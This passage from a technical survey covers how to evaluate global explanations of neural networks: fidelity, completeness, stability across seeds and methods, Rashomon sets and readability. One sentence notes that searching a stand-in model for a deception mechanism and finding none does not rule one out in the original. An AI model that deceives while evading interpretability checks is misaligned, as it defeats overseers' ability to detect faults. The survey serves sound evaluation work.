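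For a single output, there can be several minimal sets of features, meaning sets that are enough to determine the output but would not be if any feature were removed. Normal temperature and normal pressure are enough to keep the network from raising an alarm, and so are normal temperature and normal flow. For the model as a whole, Bassan and colleagues prove that there is exactly one minimal set. It contains every feature that can change the output for at least one input, so features outside it never affect the output. This is a strong guarantee, but the set may contain nearly every feature, because it must include even those that matter in only one case out of billions.

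To find the minimal set, an algorithm can start with all the features and try to drop each in turn, checking whether the rest still settle the answer. The cost depends on the type of model:

| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether a sufficient set of a given size exists | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
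| Count how often a set preserves the answer | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" is easy to confirm. Here, two inputs that agree on S but get different answers prove that S is insufficient. But every known algorithm that can confirm all "yes" cases may take exponential time. Computer scientists believe #P-complete problems are harder still. The result for linear models is surprising because people often treat a weighted sum of features as a standard example of a readable model.

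Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a looser definition that requires the set to settle the answer only most of the time:

E_x[ Pr_z( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ] ≥ δ

If one input is drawn at random, and then a second is drawn that has the same values for the features in S, the model must give both the same answer with probability at least δ.

In the plant example, an explanation can count as sufficient and still leave out the reason for some alarms. Suppose the engineers record temperature only as above or below the limit. The 15 hot cases always get the same answer. Of the 85 others, six cause alarms and 79 do not, so two drawn at random get the same answer about 87 percent of the time. The overall figure for temperature alone is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.87, or 0.89. If the engineers set δ at 0.85, temperature counts as sufficient, and the explanation omits pressure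 and flow, which account for six alarms.

The looser definition makes minimal sets much easier to find. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers the average probability, so an algorithm can remove features one by one until any further removal would bring that average below δ. On a fixed data set, this takes polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time. However, the minimal set is no longer unique, and the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, so two engineers could get different sets from the same network and data.

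A fixed data set is also a small sample of the possible inputs. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so 10,000 records cover at most 1 percent of them. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) therefore uses the whole input space, which includes every combination. Its algorithm runs the network on new inputs and breaks the network's behaviour into parts that each depend on a particular group of features. It then looks for the set of at most k features that accounts for the most behaviour. With a probability that the user chooses, the amount accounted for is within ε of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features and in (ck/ε)^k, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take, so the algorithm is practical only when k is small.

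Koriche and Bounia tested the algorithm on small neural networks trained on nine data sets with 8 to 20 features. It found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, against 211 for a simpler method that adds one feature at a time. On the five data sets they report in most detail, choosing five features took 4 to 41 minutes, compared with less than a second for the simpler method. With around 60 features, a run took several hours and the guarantee became meaningless, because the margin was larger than any possible gain from an explanation. Even in the main tests, the margin was wide, at 0.35 on an error that cannot exceed 0.5, although the largest actual shortfall was only 0.004. The method also assumes that features vary independently, but some are linked, such as temperature and pressure in a sealed vessel.

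The extra work helps when features matter only in combination. In one artificial test, a distracting feature was useful by itself, while the others helped only as a complete group. The simpler method selected the distracting feature and then stopped in 28 of 30 runs with three or more features to find. The new algorithm found the full set every time.

### Looking for an unknown hazard

The table compares five possible explanations of the plant's network, assuming that it has only the two known triggers.

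| Explanation | Cases in which it gives an answer | Alarms accounted for | Includes every feature the network uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature causes a shutdown | 15 of 100 | 15 of 21 | No |
| The same, and otherwise nothing happens | 100 of 100 | 15 of 21 | No |
| The network always shuts the plant down | 100 of 100 | 21 of 21 | No |
| The output depends on temperature, pressure and flow | 0 of 100 | 0 of 21 | Yes |
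| High temperature, or low pressure with high flow, causes a shutdown | 21 of 100 | 21 of 21 | Yes |

An engineer looking for an unexpected hazard would do better with the list of three features than with the temperature rule and its "otherwise" clause. The list gives no limits and predicts no alarms, but it would prompt someone to test what happens when the pressure drops. The "otherwise" clause turns a visible gap into a false statement. A gap between two extracted rules can likewise be useful if the engineers can see it, because it marks conditions they still have to test.

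The share of decisions covered also matters for this search, provided that engineers count the dangerous decisions separately and include the two dangerous cases in which the network raised no alarm. A list of what causes alarms helps with those two cases only if it is complete enough to compare with a list of known dangers. If an attacker may choose the input, every input also needs a usable explanation.

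Contribution sums and concept scores are less helpful. A sum can be correct for one output without being informative about the next, and a concept score is an average. The four film-review concepts scored 0.97, but the missing 0.03 amounts to about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, or 150 reviews in a test set of 12,500, and a rare fault could easily affect no more reviews than that.

A set of rules can cover all the test data and still miss much of the model's behaviour. A rare third trigger, like a rare failure, might never occur in the 100 test cases, so the rules could account for all 21 alarms and omit that trigger. A strict global sufficient reason avoids this weakness because it is defined over all possible inputs, but it takes a lot of computation to find and identifies only the features involved.

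Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) show in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that an explanation can match a model on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. They trained small language models to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep, then simplified each one by compressing the internal numbers that determine which earlier symbols it attends to. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified version matched nearly 100 percent of the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original still closed the brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified version often made different predictions.

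A simplified model can also lead people to overestimate the original. Friedman and colleagues tried another simplification, in which the model attends to only one earlier symbol at a time. It matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. The researchers found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages.

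Incomplete coverage limits what anyone can conclude from finding nothing wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, discusses methods that study a large model through a more readable stand-in trained to reproduce its internal activity. It gives the example of researchers who search such a stand-in for a mechanism of deception and do not find one. They have learned that the stand-in has no such mechanism that they could recognise, but the original model may still have one.

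## Stability across repeated runs and new initialisations

Engineers measure stability by comparing at least two explanations with each other, whereas they measure fidelity and completeness by comparing an explanation with its network. The meaning of any difference between the explanations depends on what changed between the runs that produced them.

### Four tests

An explainer, a program that produces explanations, often makes random choices, such as which inputs to test the network on. Engineers can have the explainer make these choices again without changing the network, or they can change the network, its training data or the explanation method.

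| What the engineers change | What they keep | What a difference can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random choices | Network, data and method | The explanation contains random error |
| The network's initialisation | Data and method | The networks work differently, or the explainer is unreliable |
| The training data | Training procedure and method | Either of these, or the network depends heavily on particular records |
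| The explanation method | Network and data | The methods measure different things, or at least one is wrong |

Only the first test, repeated runs on the same network, can show by itself that an explanation contains error. If two runs give different scores for the same quantity, at least one score is inexact. Some explainers make no random choices, so they always pass this test, even if their explanations are wrong.

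Retraining mixes the explainer's randomness with differences between the networks. Engineers can separate the two by explaining each network several times. If φ is the importance score of one feature, then

Var(φ) = E[Var(φ | network)] + Var(E[φ | network])

The first term on the right is the average spread among repeated explanations of one network. The second is the spread between the networks' average scores. Suppose three runs on one network give temperature scores of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, and three runs on another give 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. The explainer's randomness changes the score by a few hundredths, while retraining changes the average by 0.30.

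That gap could still arise because the networks use temperature differently or because the explainer is sensitive to details of the weights that hardly affect the outputs. An evaluator can find out which by changing only the temperature in the inputs to both networks and comparing the outputs.

### Measuring overlap

Researchers who compare two feature rankings usually look only at the top k features of each, since people rarely read further. Let A_k and B_k be these two sets. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

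J = |A_k ∩ B_k| / |A_k ∪ B_k|

Jaccard similarity ignores the order of the features. Average overlap takes it into account by comparing the first feature on each list, then the first two, and so on down to k:

AO = (1/k) · Σ |A_d ∩ B_d| / d, for d = 1 to k

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Suppose one explanation of the plant's network ranks temperature first, pressure second and flow third. Two other explanations might compare with it as follows:

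| Other ranking | Jaccard similarity | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, pressure, vibration | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Vibration, pressure, temperature | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Neither measure corrects for chance agreement. Two random rankings of p features have an expected average overlap of (k + 1)/(2p) over the top k. For the top ten, this is 0.42 with 13 features but close to zero with 13,000, so a score of 0.4 is evidence of stability only when there are many more than 13 features.

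Jaccard similarity can also compare the cases that two rules flag. Suppose the plant's network also receives a vibration reading, which it ignores. The engineers train a second, equally accurate network on the same data with a different seed. From this one, the extraction program returns the rule "shut down if vibration is above the limit".

| | Vibration rule flags the case | Vibration rule does not | Total |
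|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature rule flags the case | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Temperature rule does not | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The two rules give the same answer in 93 of the 100 cases, which would be the result under the 1995 consistency criterion. In 81 of those 93 cases, neither rule flags the case. Two rules that flagged 15 and 16 cases at random would agree on about 74 of the 100. Both rules flag 12 of the 19 cases that at least one of them flags, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.63. The similarity between their conditions is zero because one rule uses only temperature and the other only vibration.

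A failing pump might overheat and shake at the same time, which would explain why the rules usually agree. A blocked cooling pipe might cause heat without vibration, and the rules would then make opposite predictions. The engineers cannot tell from the rules whether the second network uses vibration. It may use temperature, with the extraction program picking vibration as a stand-in.

### A large study of global rankings

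Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured the stability of global explanations for models trained on tables of data. They used 13 data sets on which models predict a category and 13 on which models predict a number. The number of features ranged from 7 to 13,244, the latter in a set of gene-activity measurements from tumours. They compared 14 ways of ranking features:

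| Source of the ranking | Methods |
|---|---|
| The model's own weights or splits | Lasso, ridge and linear support vector machine (all weighted sums); decision tree, random forest and XGBoost (one or more trees) |
| A neural network's internal calculations or its response to blanked-out inputs | DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, epsilon-LRP, saliency maps, integrated gradients, occlusion |
| Any model's outputs | Permutation importance, Shapley values |

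Gan and colleagues applied permutation importance and SHAP to ridge models, random forests, XGBoost and neural networks. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much the model's error grows. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution, called its Shapley value. Where a method explained single predictions, they combined its scores over many records to get one ranking for the whole model.

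For each data set they followed the same procedure:

1. Put a random 70 percent of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Train each model and rank its features.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on the test set.
4. Repeat this 100 times and calculate how similar the rankings are.

The main results use the average overlap of the top ten features. Any two training sets shared about 70 percent of their records, so the changes to the data were moderate.

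Most rankings changed a good deal and were less stable than the models' predictions. On a set of DNA-sequencing data, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. A method could also be stable on one data set and unstable on another. Ridge models scored 0.81 on the tumour data and 0.22 on the DNA data, although both sets have more features than records.

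On average, random forests gave the most stable rankings, whether the researchers used the forest's own scores or permutation importance. Shapley values and the methods for neural networks gave the least stable. No method was the most stable on every data set. Simple models were not reliably more stable than complicated ones, which suggests that a readable model does not automatically give a more dependable account of the data.

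Feature rankings were more stable for regression than for classification, but chance may explain part of the difference. Three of the regression data sets on which simpler models did well have 13 features or fewer, so even random top-ten lists would overlap heavily.

Methods also disagreed with each other when trained on the same records. Agreement was highest among the tree-based and linear models, and permutation importance tended to match the ranking of the model it explained. Much of the disagreement was between methods applied to different models, so it does not show how much two methods would disagree about one network.

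Gan and colleagues also looked for a link between accuracy and stability. Within a data set, the more accurate models did not generally have more stable rankings. Only two data sets showed a significant relationship, and in one of them this was because the neural networks did poorly on both measures. No method gave significantly more stable rankings on the data sets where its predictions were more accurate. A high test score is therefore no substitute for a stability test. However, a modest link is still possible, because the study had at most 13 data sets for each method and the results varied widely.

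The low scores for neural networks also need careful interpretation. The networks had only two hidden layers, and the researchers trained them for just two passes over the data on classification tasks and ten on regression tasks. Longer training might have changed the result.

The study also cannot show how much initialisation matters, because each repeat changed both the starting weights and the training records. For some methods, the explainer's own sampling varied too. Gan and colleagues recommend random re-initialisation as a stability test but did not run it separately.

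### Changing only the seed

Two earlier experiments held the data fixed. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained networks to classify texts such as film reviews and hospital notes, using ten seeds for each network. On average, 40 to 60 percent of the words that mattered most to each decision differed between seeds.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, studied networks that recognise handwritten digits and networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. Between runs they kept the training images and the network's design the same and changed only the seed, the order of the images or the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training). They explained the networks' outputs with SHAP and integrated gradients.

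Their measure of stability is unusual. For each pair of networks, they trained a simple classifier to guess which network an explanation came from, and defined consistency as

C = 1 − average of 2|M − 0.5|

where M is the classifier's accuracy. If the explanations are indistinguishable, the classifier is right half the time and C is 1. If it is always right, C is 0. For four digit networks that differed only in their seed, the classifiers were right about 97 percent of the time, so consistency was only about 0.05. Across the networks in the study it averaged 33 percent, which means that the classifier could identify the network about five times in six.

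This test is severe because a classifier can pick up a faint difference spread over thousands of pixels, even if the explanations would look the same to a doctor. Watson and colleagues also scored each classifier on the explanations it had trained on, so it may have memorised some of them. For comparison, they tested a support vector machine, whose training problem has a single best solution, and its consistency was 94 percent. They tested it only on the digits, however, so this result does not show that such a model would give stable explanations of X-rays.

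Both experiments concerned explanations of single inputs, but rankings for a whole model can be much more stable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) compared SHAP rankings from models trained with different seeds on elite football data. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.99 for random forests and 0.91 for a neural network. A whole-model ranking averages over many cases, which may cancel out differences that matter in a single case. There are also far fewer football statistics than pixels in an X-ray, and neighbouring pixels can often replace each other.

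Other kinds of explanation also vary. The ten decision trees that Schaaf and colleagues extracted from their mushroom networks often disagreed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that often fewer than half of the concepts learned by one popular method recur when researchers change the seed.

### Separating the network's seed from the explainer's

None of these figures shows how much of the variation comes from the explainer. To measure this, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used separate seeds for training the model and for SHAP.

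SHAP needs random choices because it has to estimate what a model would predict without some of the features. It fills the gaps with values from other records, called the background:

v(S) = E_Z[ f(x_S, Z_rest) ]

Here x is the case to explain, S is the set of features that keep their real values, and Z is a random background record that supplies values for the other features. A feature's contribution is the average change in v from adding it to S. Using every record as background would take too long, so the researchers drew 100 at random, which is a common choice. Drawing a different 100 can change the contributions.

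On two small data sets, with 392 patients and 988 borrowers, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did. Redrawing the background had the larger effect on two data sets with about 45,000 records each. Hwang and colleagues suggest that models vary more when they have little data to learn from.

The rerun test included a transformer, a type of neural network, trained on one of the large datasets to predict whether borrowers would get into financial trouble. With the same network and borrower, the leading feature differed between two runs in 43 percent of comparisons. On the two small datasets, the leading feature stayed first in about 96 percent of runs.

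A common measure of the distance between two lists of scores exceeded the researchers' threshold in at most a negligible share of comparisons. For the transformer, however, the top three features changed by more than the threshold set for them in 24 to 49 percent of comparisons. These results are compatible because a small change in scores can alter the ranking. For example, a tiny error can reverse the order of two features that score 0.101 and 0.099, but the scores still show that the features matter about equally in both runs.

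These explanations also covered single cases, and averaging them into a global ranking should remove some of the random error. Averaging will remove less of it if every explanation uses the same 100 background records, because an unusual background then shifts all the scores in the same direction.

Explanation methods that make no random choices give the same result each time they are run on the same model and data, but retraining the model can still change their results. Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, tested 20 such methods on neural networks that detect malicious web addresses and identify which malware generated them. Infected computers generate long lists of these addresses and try them one by one until they reach the attacker. Security teams retrain the networks when new malware appears. If retraining changes the explanations for familiar malware, it could confuse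 the analysts who rely on them.

Drichel and Meyer trained four networks of the same design and measured how much each character's importance varied between them, as a standard deviation:

| Method | Average variation, lower is more stable |
|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.08 |
| LRP with the z-plus rule | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 |
| Plain gradient | 0.28 |

All the methods explained the same four networks, so differences between the networks cannot alone account for the gaps in the table. But a more stable method is not necessarily better. Drichel and Meyer warn that several features may predict the same class equally well, so the networks may have learned different features, and a good explainer should show this. Their experiment also does not isolate the effect of initialisation, because each network trained on a different three-quarters of the data.

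### Changing the method

Explanation methods sometimes contradict each other about the same prediction by the same network. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used four methods to explain one positive prediction from a network that predicts diabetes. Plain gradients ranked a score for family history first, while SHAP ranked blood glucose first. SHAP also treated the patient's body-mass index as evidence against diabetes, whereas LIME and integrated gradients treated it as evidence for diabetes.

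The choice of method also affects which network looks more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five categories, such as tuberculosis and COVID-19. Each had an AUC above 0.99. For each network, they measured the Jaccard similarity between the areas highlighted in heat maps from an early and a late stage of training. They used two methods of drawing the maps and 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages.

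| Network | Similarity with LayerCAM | Similarity with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. A company could therefore make its network look more stable by reporting only the method that gives the better result. Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the method used, and claims of general stability to be based on several methods.

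They describe the result as a complete reversal, but only the top two networks change places, and the second method separates them by 0.047. The experiment also compares two stages of training, not two seeds. The networks became more accurate between the stages, so some of the change in the heat maps may correctly reflect that the networks had learned to use different parts of the input.

### When explanations ought to differ

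Retraining can change how a model works, and a correct explanation will then change too, which is a difficulty for every test that involves retraining. As Molnar warned, models that make similar predictions from different features should get different explanations. An explainer that gave both of the plant's networks the temperature rule would be perfectly stable, but it would be wrong about the second network if that network really used vibration. Rawal and colleagues make this a requirement, which they call model relativism: explanations should differ when the models' internal mechanisms differ, and match when the mechanisms match.

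Equally good models with different mechanisms are common. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts how Breiman imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data and so reach different conclusions about how nature works.

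A Rashomon set is a collection of such models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines it as all models whose loss, or error, is within a relative tolerance ε of the best one found:

L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) · L(f_best)

If the plant's best network makes five errors in 100 cases and ε is 0.2, every network with at most six errors belongs to the set. The set also depends on whether the engineers measure error over the whole population of cases or on a validation sample. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which studies conflicting explanations of street scenes, defines a version for each. With 100 cases the two sets can differ considerably, since five observed errors are compatible with a true error rate from about 2 to 11 percent.

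Whether the Rashomon effect excuses an unstable explanation depends on what the explanation is about. A cancer researcher may want to know which genes are related to a tumour and use the model only as a means to that end. If retraining the model replaces half the genes listed in the explanation, the researcher has no good reason to prefer the first list, however faithfully it described the first model. Gan and colleagues had this use in mind when they called stability a prerequisite for reliable discoveries.

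An engineer who has to approve a particular network needs a true description of that network. The description isn't false just because a different network is equally accurate. Madhyastha and Jain raised the same issue when they asked whether an interpretation describes one trained model or a whole class of models.

Agreement between networks does not justify conclusions about the world, because networks trained on similar data can learn the same misleading pattern. In Drichel and Meyer's study, every explanation method marked "www." as a sign of a harmless address. The explanations were right about the networks, since 74 percent of the malicious addresses that the networks had caught escaped detection once the prefix was added. But the prefix was only more common among the harmless addresses in the training data. It does not make an address safe, and an attacker could easily add it.

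An engineer cannot dismiss differences between networks, because networks that differ may behave differently in new conditions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined policies, which are models that choose a series of actions. A formal check confirmed that the policies behaved identically in the original environment, but explanations showed that they depended on different features. Their behaviour diverged when the environment changed.

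The disagreement between the two rules is a reason to test both networks on a vessel that is hot but not vibrating, since the 100 recorded cases may contain few examples of this. If the second network fails to shut the plant down, it has a dangerous fault that its good test score did not reveal, and the unstable explanation helped the engineers find it.

Rawal and colleagues also require that an explanation not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data. This protects against developers who hide discrimination by making a model behave well only on such inputs. The requirement is harder to apply here because a hot vessel without vibration, like one with low pressure, could occur even if it is missing from the plant's records.

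### Criteria for a robust explanation

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, are philosophers of science who build both sides of the objection into their criteria. They first require each explanation method to be robust. For global explanations, this means that

D(f, f′) < ε ⇒ d(X(f), X(f′)) < δ

D(f, f′) > ε′ ⇒ d(X(f), X(f′)) > δ′

Here X(f) is the explanation of model f, D measures the difference between two models, d measures the difference between two explanations, and the Greek letters are tolerances that depend on the application. The first line requires similar models to have similar explanations. The second requires different models to have different explanations, but allows exceptions if they are rare enough.

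Once several methods have passed this test, Schuster and Boge require them to agree about the model. They borrow this reasoning from experimental science, where a result is more credible if instruments with different weaknesses all detect it. The methods must have the same aim, so comparing a global ranking with a local one would make no sense. The methods must also disagree where they should, because methods that agree about everything may share an error.

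The second line of the formula is important because an explainer can be stable simply by being insensitive to a model's weights. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) found explanations that did not change when the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones.

In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar pair of requirements for image explanations. They trained networks on different parts of a data set. If two networks both classified an image correctly, their explanations should be close, and if only one was correct, the explanations should differ. They argued that these tests are needed in addition to fidelity because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a network that guesses at random.

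All such criteria require deciding when two models are similar, which is difficult. Schuster and Boge suggest that D could usually compare the models' outputs. Each of the plant's networks is wrong in five of the 100 cases, so they can disagree in at most ten and are fairly similar by this measure. The temperature and vibration rules would then count as evidence against the extraction method. If D instead compares the networks' mechanisms, they are different, and the same two rules count in the method's favour.

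Schuster and Boge allow for more elaborate measures that take the network's design into account. But the plant's networks share a design and differ only in their weights, which nobody can read. Experiments that change temperature and vibration separately can partly avoid this problem, because they compare the networks' responses without relying on either rule.

Schuster and Boge set no pass thresholds for their criteria. They present the criteria as necessary conditions and acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong. They leave future experiments to determine how strongly robustness correlates with correctness.

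### Remedies and their costs

Fixing an explainer's random seed is the easiest way to make it stable. Everyone who runs it then gets the same answer, which helps an auditor reproduce a result, but the random error remains and nobody can see it.

Using more samples reduces the random error. If runs are independent, averaging n of them divides the typical random error by √n, so halving it takes four times as much computation. This can take a long time. For one of the large credit data sets, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a specialised processor to explain 9,000 predictions once, and five runs required five such computations.

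Summarising the background records as a few typical ones takes less computation and greatly reduced the variation between runs, but it moved the explanations away from those based on the full background. For a decision tree trained on the same data, the top three features differed from that reference by more than the researchers' threshold in 89 percent of comparisons, against 6 percent with ordinary random samples. These differences are not simply errors, because the summary slightly changes the quantity that SHAP calculates.

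Variation between networks needs different remedies, such as averaging the explanations of several networks. This can help a researcher who wants to learn about the world, but it can mislead an engineer. If one of the plant's two networks depends on temperature and the other on vibration, the average ranking gives the two features equal weight, although neither network does.

The engineer could instead install an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, and explain it as a single model. An ensemble is often more accurate than a single network. In Watson and colleagues' experiments, three X-ray networks together were right in about 81 percent of cases, compared with about 76 percent for one. But the company has to train and run every network in the ensemble, and the ensembles' explanations also changed when the researchers retrained them.

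Changes to training can make the networks themselves more alike. Madhyastha and Jain averaged each network's weights over the course of training, which reduced the variation in accuracy between seeds by 72 percent on average. Accuracy sometimes fell, as it did for one type of network that classified hospital notes about diabetes, where the average dropped from 87.4 to 85.9 percent. Fel and colleagues got more stable explanations from networks built so that their outputs cannot change faster than their inputs, and report similar accuracy to ordinary networks. A developer can use this remedy only before training, so it does not help a regulator who receives a finished model.

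Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the variation rather than a single result. The plant's engineers could train ten networks and report how many gave the temperature rule and how many gave the vibration rule. They would also need to report the rule for the network they intend to install, how often that rule changed when they repeated the extraction, and the results of testing that network with heat and vibration separately.

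## Readability and conflicts between the criteria

Readability is how easily the intended reader can understand and use an explanation. An explanation can be accurate, complete and stable but still be useless to engineers who cannot follow it. Researchers measure readability either by size (the number of rules, conditions or features) or by performance (what readers can do with the explanation when tested).

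### Counting rules and testing readers

An explanation's length is easy to count, but some explanations are harder to read than others of the same length. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules about which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They analysed answers from 367 people, who had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the facts would affect it. Correct answers took roughly 10 seconds longer with longer rule sets and roughly 20 seconds longer with newly defined concepts, while repeating the same conditions made little difference.

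Readers also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a recurring combination of conditions had its own name than when the rules spelled it out. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) varied the size of global surrogates for two neural networks, one for mushrooms and one for wines. Their 340 participants saw a decision tree, a list of weights or a mixture of the two, and every surrogate agreed with its network on 90 percent of the cases shown. Using three levels of tests in the tree instead of two, or six weights instead of three, made no significant difference. The better format depended on the data. With the explanation in front of them, people correctly predicted the mushroom network's answer 79 percent of the time from the tree and 66 percent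 from the weights. For the wines, people working from memory were correct 72 percent of the time after studying the weights and 64 percent after studying the tree.

These percentages measure simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can correctly predict a model's outputs when they have its explanations. The measure combines readability with fidelity. For a yes-or-no output, if a reader's slips are unrelated to the surrogate's errors,

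q = F·a + (1 − F)(1 − a)

Here q is how often the reader predicts the model correctly, F is the surrogate's fidelity, and a is how often the reader applies the surrogate correctly. With F at 0.90, the mushroom tree's score of 79 percent implies that people applied the tree correctly about 86 percent of the time. A perfectly readable tree with a fidelity of 79 percent would have produced the same score, so a simulatability score should be reported with a fidelity score.

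People who can predict a model may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants saw the formula behind them. Participants who saw a two-feature formula were best at predicting the model. Yet people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model when it greatly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference almost vanished when the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual, so the extra detail had probably distracted people. Safety engineers read explanations largely to find faults, so a readability test for them should include faulty predictions.

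Correct predictions do not prove understanding either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves on which a heat map marked the part that had supposedly decided an AI's answer. People correctly predicted 69 percent of the answers when the marking was fully correct, 62.5 percent when it was 85 percent correct, 54 percent when it was 70 percent correct and 52.5 percent when it was 55 percent correct. Guessing would give 50 percent. The drop from 69 to 62.5 percent was too uncertain to count as an effect, so readers may not benefit from every gain in fidelity. Even with fully correct markings, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern that decided the answers, and some who predicted well named the wrong one. The heat maps explained single outputs, so these percentages may not apply to global explanations.

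Studies with people are hard to run at scale, so some researchers use language models as stand-in readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the stand-ins can bypass the explanation. If they can predict the model's outputs without it, their success is not evidence that the explanation is readable.

### Why a short explanation can mislead

The chemical plant's temperature rule would do very well on both kinds of measure. It has one condition, which any engineer could apply without error. Using the rule, the engineer would correctly predict the network's output in every test case except the six alarms that the rule leaves out, so the rule would look excellent in a simulatability test on randomly chosen cases.

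The engineer also cannot tell from a single rule whether the network is simple or the extraction program stopped early. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment in which people needed complete explanations to understand a system accurately, and other work in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. Readable explanations also misled the law students about the bail model.

### Gains that cost something elsewhere

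In the plant example, one more rule with two conditions accounts for all six missing alarms, so the explanation gets only slightly longer. It would have to grow more if each of those alarms had its own cause. Suppose that six different pairs of conditions caused one alarm each, and that the engineers repeated the extraction on 70 of the 100 cases, chosen at random. A program that can find a cause only if it appears in the sample would often miss some of the six.

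| Explanation | Conditions | Fidelity | Alarms accounted for | Chance that the 70 cases include every cause described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature rule | 1 | 94% | 15 of 21 | Nearly 100% |
| The same, with three of the rare causes | 7 | 97% | 18 of 21 | 34% |
| The same, with all six rare causes | 13 | 100% | 21 of 21 | 11% |

Each added rule raises fidelity and coverage but makes the explanation longer and less likely to be the same when generated again. An engineer who insisted on a short, stable explanation would end up with only the temperature rule and miss the rare causes that matter for safety.

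Stability can also conflict with fidelity. For example, the average over the plant's temperature and vibration networks is steadier but describes neither network. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, add that if a model's decisions are unstable, a faithful explanation must be unstable too. They also note that fidelity can conflict with agreement with what the reader already knows. The asthma rule, for instance, was valuable because it contradicted the doctors.

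### Meeting a criterion with an empty explanation

An explanation can score perfectly on one criterion while telling its reader nothing. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measure stability as

score = 1 / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the average change in an explanation after a small change to, for example, the input or the network. An explainer that always returns the same list has a Δ of zero and a perfect score of 1, whatever the model does. In their test, such an explainer scored 1.00 for stability over time and about zero for usefulness, which they measured by how well a simple model could predict from the top-ranked features. An explainer that used the network's gradients scored only 0.21 for stability but 0.87 for usefulness.

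Sengupta and colleagues conclude that an explanation must be stable to be useful, but that stability is not sufficient. Their figures support the second claim better than the first, since the useful explainer was the unstable one. They also report perfect stability for a method called MCIR, but this is not an experimental finding because MCIR's Δ is zero by construction. They argue that MCIR, unlike a fixed list, depends on the model and the input.

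The other criteria have similar loopholes:

| Criterion | An empty way to meet it | A check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Always give the model's most common answer | Compare the score with that baseline |
| Coverage | Add an "otherwise" clause | Measure fidelity separately where the clause applies |
| Stability | Give every network the same explanation | Explain a network with random weights |
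| Small size | Leave almost everything out | Ask readers to predict the model in rare cases |

A check is worth running only if a bad explanation can fail it, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two such checks, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018:

- Model randomisation: replace the network's trained weights with random values, all at once or layer by layer, and explain it again.
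- Data randomisation: shuffle the correct answers among the training examples, train a new network on them and explain that.

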